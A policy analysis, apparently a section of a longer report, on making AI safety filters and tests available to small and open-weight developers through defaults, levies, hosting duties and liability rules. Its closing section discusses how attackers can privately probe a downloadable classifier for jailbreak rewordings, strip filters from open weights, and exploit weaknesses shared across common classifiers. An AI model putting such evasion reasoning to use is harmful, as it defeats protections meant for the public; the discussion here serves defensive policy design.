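A business that builds on another company's model can often get a safety filter for free but may not use it. The Center for American Progress' *To Implement AI Responsibly, Third-Party Deployments Must Require Safeguards* (2024) reviewed the policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta. All six had content safety tools, and at least three offered them for free, but only Microsoft reviewed customers' requests to weaken or turn off its abuse monitoring. The think tank wants developers to require the tools and turn them on by default. It also wants clearer instructions for customers and a way for the public to report harmful output directly to the model's developer.

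Turning safety tools on by default can get more small firms to use them without adding to their work. American insurance law similarly improved small employers' plans by changing what insurers sold. If 30% of 1,000 small businesses would switch on an optional filter but only 10% would switch off a default one, making the filter a default would raise the number protected from 300 to 900.

A rule requiring companies to supply their models with filters on would have to define "on", because companies supply filters differently. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) found that OpenAI offers a free moderation service that the customer's software must call separately, Amazon sells a configurable filter, and Google lets customers choose how strictly to block four kinds of harm. A rule requiring a minimum result, such as blocking a given share of a standard set of harmful requests, would be easier to apply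 to all three.

This proposal reaches only customers. The ten-person firm could have had a working filter on the first day if it had built its product on OpenAI's model, but it would get nothing for a model it publishes itself. Alibaba would have to supply filters to businesses that use its hosted service, but anyone who downloaded the weights could leave them out.

Documentation can accompany the weights, however. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* proposes a "safety card" that would describe which models a model was derived from, its safety training and the results of safety tests. With a card for the Qwen model it started from, the ten-person firm would know which protections its retraining might undo. The paper also proposes standard use policies and licences written for open weights, but the licence terms would probably help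 less. *Beyond the Binary* cites allegations that Meta's models were put to military use in China despite a licence that prohibited it.

### A testing service funded by a levy

For a small firm, skilled labour costs more than computation, so a service that runs tests would help more than software. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes that AI companies pay fees into a protected fund for independent evaluation. The companies could not choose their evaluator or influence the result. The paper cites as precedents the fees that drug companies have paid for FDA reviews since 1992 and the nonprofit board that oversees the auditors of American public companies.

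Other proposals divide the cost differently. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier companies pay into a common fund. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* would let industry pay for shared testing infrastructure but not for writing the standards that define "safe". *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) favours publicly funded institutes that build and maintain tests, and suggests that current pay for expert evaluators may be too low. Hatheway would combine government and philanthropic money to support a network of independent research institutes.

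These proposals focus on assessing companies' models for the public's benefit. None includes a free service for small developers, so extending the proposals to cover one is an inference. Giving 200 developers the evaluation budgeted earlier would cost 200 × $87,960, or about $17.6 million. Split equally among five frontier companies, that is about $3.5 million each.

Finding the staff would be harder, partly because the frontier companies want to hire the same people. Each evaluation takes 16 staff weeks and 20 days of specialists' time, or about 20 weeks of skilled work. Two hundred evaluations would take about 4,000 weeks, or a year's work for about 87 people.

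Screening would make the service more manageable. One pass through the seven ordinary benchmarks costs about $790, and a week of staff time to check the results costs $3,000. If a tenth of the developers then needed the full evaluation, the total would be

200 × $3,790 + 20 × $87,960 ≈ $2.5 million,

and the work would occupy about 13 people. Some models that succeed only occasionally at dangerous tasks would pass the screen, so the service should send doubtful cases on for full testing.

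Slow testing is another likely weakness. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that a proposed US framework for mandatory tests would let developers release a model if the government's testers missed their deadline. The requirement would therefore work only if the testers had enough staff. For an open-weight model, a missed deadline could mean an untested release that nobody can reverse. With no deadline, though, a small firm could wait for months behind larger companies. Reserving some testing places for small developers would help, as would a time limit like the 120 days the FDA has to authorise samples of restricted drugs.

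The proposal for a protected fund would charge fees to companies that develop, deploy or apply AI. These could include the ten-person firm, so the proposal also needs an exemption for small companies. The FDA waives the application fee for a small company's first drug, and an AI levy could include a similar waiver.

With a waiver, the ten-person firm would gain more from this proposal than from any other. It would get an outside evaluation without hiring anyone, and the evaluators would keep the dangerous questions to themselves. Alibaba could pay for its own tests and might not submit a model early. The service could still test Alibaba's weights without permission and warn others of any problem, but only after their release.

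### Making hosting companies run the filters

A law could also put the duty on the companies between a model's developer and its users. In *Moderating model marketplaces*, Gorwa and Veale (2023) studied Hugging Face, GitHub and Civitai, where people upload models for others to download, and suggested how such sites could act as a fair "regulatory access point". *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) proposes a similar role for cloud companies, including keeping records and verifying customers' identities.

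Hosting companies already do some of this. Google runs its own child abuse classifier on images that its cloud customers send to Anthropic's models, in addition to Anthropic's safeguards. It also keeps prompts and responses for certain advanced models for 60 days, whatever the developer's policy. Ansari examined 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or controlling models in use and found that the technology behind 15 was already in commercial production.

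A legislature could require frontier developers to supply a classifier and hosts to run it. This idea is an inference from the accommodation for contraception, under which an insurer or claims processor provided the coverage when an employer objected to doing so. Hosts have engineers and already handle every request, so nearly all hosted models could end up using the classifier. A 3-billion-parameter classifier that reads everything once would add roughly 10% to the computation of a model that uses 30 billion parameters for each token.

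Competition makes hosts unlikely to add filters voluntarily. The Manhattan Institute memo says that many companies can offer the same open model, which pushes prices towards the cost of computing. If every host in a country had a duty to add a filter, no host would be at a disadvantage for adding one first, though customers could still go abroad.

The duty would not cover private copies, and Ansari concludes that none of the 20 methods would be adequate against a highly capable state. Monitoring hosted models also lets someone read what users write, which a hospital or law firm might not accept.

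Download sites could cover some of the remaining models by requiring a completed safety card. Hugging Face could cover about half of its downloads by applying the rule to just 2,875 models, or 0.15% of those it hosts. But people could post the same files elsewhere, and a card would not stop deliberate misuse.

If a hosting company offered the ten-person firm's model, the firm would get a filter without any work. But hosts have little reason to offer an obscure model, and most of its users might run it themselves. The effect on Alibaba's models would be much larger, because American and European hosts would have to filter them whether or not Alibaba cooperated. No other proposal here would achieve that.

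### Duties that depend on capability

Thresholds based on training computation miss small but dangerous models, and they also ignore computation used after training. In Ansari's example, an ability that would normally take 10^26 FLOP of training might need only 10^24 if the model could make many attempts or reason for longer.

A US bill described in King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* would instead cover a model that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit" high performance on tasks that pose serious risks, for example to national security or public health. A board at the National Institute of Standards and Technology would develop and periodically reassess the tests. The wording on modification matters for open-weight models because it covers what they can do after someone retrains them.

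Tests go out of date, and a board would need money to replace them. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, exaggerated when he argued that formal regulation would be obsolete within 48 hours, as reported in The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*.

The ten-person firm might have to spend $88,000 to find out whether such a rule applied to it. It would be fairer if the board supplied or ran the test for free, and if the firm faced no penalty until the board had done so. This addition is an inference, and it would allow some dangerous models to be released untested whenever the board fell behind. Alibaba can afford the tests, so the main benefit there would be that the rule covered its models at all, if American regulators could enforce it.

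Free tests would also weaken a common complaint about such rules. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that critics, including the Trump administration adviser David Sacks, fear that scrutiny of open models could entrench the largest companies. Small competitors would face a much lower barrier if they didn't have to buy the tests.

### Counting small developers instead of tools

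Suppliers could report high totals under any of these duties without helping a single small developer, and the European code's draft indicators might have had the same flaw. A better measure would count the small developers that ran a supplied tool on their own model before releasing it. The table applies both measures to three invented suppliers.

| Supplier | What it shared | Transfers | Meets the draft code's target for tools? | Small developers that used a tool |
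|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Three tools, each with the same five large companies | 15 | Yes | 0 |
| B | One classifier with 40 small developers | 40 | No | 12 |
| C | Two tests, run for 10 small developers | 20 | No | 9 |

Only Supplier A meets the old target of three tools with five recipients each, but it reaches no small developers, while every other supplier reaches at least one.

The new count would need protection against gaming. Recipients should report their use directly to the regulator, on a form that takes minutes to fill in. The regulator should count each developer once, even if several suppliers helped it, and exclude any that a supplier owns or funds. It could then check a sample of recipients. If 20 of 50 had used the tool, the true share would probably be between about 26% and 54%, so the regulator could tell that a supplier claiming 90% had overstated its figure.

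Suppliers should not be fined if recipients ignore a good tool. The enforceable part of the duty could be to make a set number of workable offers, such as 50 a year to small developers, and to answer every request within a few weeks. The regulator would separately publish the number of actual users, along with figures on requests, refusals and waiting times. Such figures are mostly missing for the CREATES Act.

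This works only when the supplier knows who its recipients are. For software that anyone can download, the regulator would have to survey small developers. It should also report what share of model downloads goes to models whose developers use the software, so that twelve obscure models do not look more important than one popular one.

### Trade secrets and compelled disclosure

A company's tests can reveal what its models do badly, and its filters can reveal how it prepares data. Holland & Knight lists trade secrets and intellectual property among the legal risks for laboratories that cooperate voluntarily. Requiring them by law to share this material would be more intrusive than voluntary cooperation.

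American pesticide law has faced the same objection. A company registering a pesticide can often rely on safety data a competitor submitted, but it may have to pay, and an arbitrator sets the amount if the two cannot agree. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the Constitution protects trade secrets in such data as property, but that the government did not take that property when it used data a company had submitted knowing the rules. By analogy, a duty to share AI tests would be safer from this objection if it applied only to tests developed after the law passed and included payment.

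But Monsanto submitted its data to get permission to sell a product, whereas a frontier developer may have built a test for its own use and asked the government for nothing. A duty to share the test would be easier to defend in court if Congress offered a benefit in return, as in the antitrust trade. Congress could also let the supplier run a secret test for others instead of handing it over. The objection still stands for guidance on filtering training data, where neither solution works well because the useful part is the detail that the company wants to keep secret. An American company might also argue that a duty to write such guidance is compelled speech.

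### Liability when a shared tool fails

If a ten-person firm's model passed a shared test and then helped someone cause serious harm, victims might sue the company that wrote the test. To limit that risk, a cautious company would share as little as the law allowed.

Legislators can answer most of this objection with a liability shield like the one that protects brand drug companies after they supply samples. The shield should not cover a supplier that hid a known defect. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, describe a related arrangement for American nuclear power, where the law caps liability at the maximum insurance available to the industry. They note that the cap ensures quick compensation but does not limit the harm.

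Liability could also give recipients a reason to use the tools. Kierans and colleagues describe a 1932 case in which a court found a tugboat's owner at fault for not having a working radio receiver, even though most tugs lacked one. The court's reason was that a receiver cost little compared with the cargo lost without it. A court might reason the same way about a developer that ignored a free classifier.

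The classifier in the earlier example left its user $30,000 a year worse off, but installing it would be cheaper if going without it added more than that in expected legal damages. Ball would instead offer a reward, protecting frontier developers from lawsuits over customers' misuse if they accept certification by a private body. Extending that offer to small developers who run the supplied tests is an inference from Ball's proposal. Neither the threat of damages nor the offer of protection would influence an anonymous publisher, because nobody could find the publisher to sue.

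### Weaker incentives to build tools

Companies may invest less in tools that they have to give away. Lawfare warns that even voluntary collaboration agreements can limit companies' independent decisions and weaken their economic incentives. For example, a test might cost $3 million to create and be worth $4 million to its maker, with half of that value coming from having it before competitors do. A company that could keep the test to itself would gain $1 million. If it had to share the test immediately, it would lose $1 million, so it would not build it. Each company might also wait for another to build the test and share it.

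The effect should be smaller for tests that the law already requires. A company that has signed the European code must evaluate its models to a high standard whether or not it shares the results, though it could still build the cheapest test that complies. A levy payment of more than $1 million would restore the incentive in the example, but someone would have to decide what each tool was worth, and a company could exaggerate its costs.

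Legislators could instead give the maker a period of exclusive use, as patents do for drugs. This would be simpler, but even a one-year delay would make the test arrive too late for comparable open models. Legislators would have to choose between paying for tools and accepting that companies will build fewer of them.

### Dependence on rivals

A small developer that relies on a competitor's test gives that competitor some power over its business. aicentral argues that a company helping to set a safety threshold can influence whether and when a competitor's model meets it. The Council on Foreign Relations' rule against industry funding for the standards would remove much of this danger. The competitor could provide the software while an independent body decided what score was acceptable.

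Suppliers can also withdraw a hosted tool or suffer a failure. An industry letter supporting open models, published by Microsoft (2026), makes a similar point that closed models can be breached or misused. A permanent licence and a downloadable copy let developers keep using a portable tool if its supplier withdraws it or fails, but they don't protect access to a service that runs on the supplier's computers.

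Shared weaknesses are harder to avoid. If 200 developers each wrote their own filter, a new jailbreak might get past 20 of them. If all 200 used the same classifier, a jailbreak that worked against one would probably work against the rest. A shared filter is still an improvement for a firm that would otherwise have none, but this weakness remains a drawback for a firm that would have built a good one itself.

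### Help for people who study the safeguards

Anyone who can download a classifier can test attacks on it in private. Suppose one in 1,000 rewordings of a dangerous request gets past it. An attacker who tries 10,000 on a private copy will find about ten that work. The same attacker has only about a 2% chance per account of finding one on a hosted service that closes accounts after 20 blocked requests.

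*A Different Approach to AI Safety* quotes the US cybersecurity agency CISA as saying that security experts generally think publishing security tools helps defenders more than attackers, who often get the tools anyway. The comparison with AI safety tools is fair for test software and for guides to writing moderation policies. It is weaker for a classifier, because an attacker needs to find only one gap, while the defender has to find and close them all.

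Attackers have little need to practise against an open-weight model's filter, since they can run the model without it. The risk is greatest for those who use the same classifier to protect a hosted service, including the company that supplied it. That company could share a different version from the one it relies on, and recipients could keep their written policies private. Practising on the shared classifier would then be less useful, but tricks that beat one classifier often work on similar ones, so wide sharing would still make hosted filters somewhat easier to defeat.
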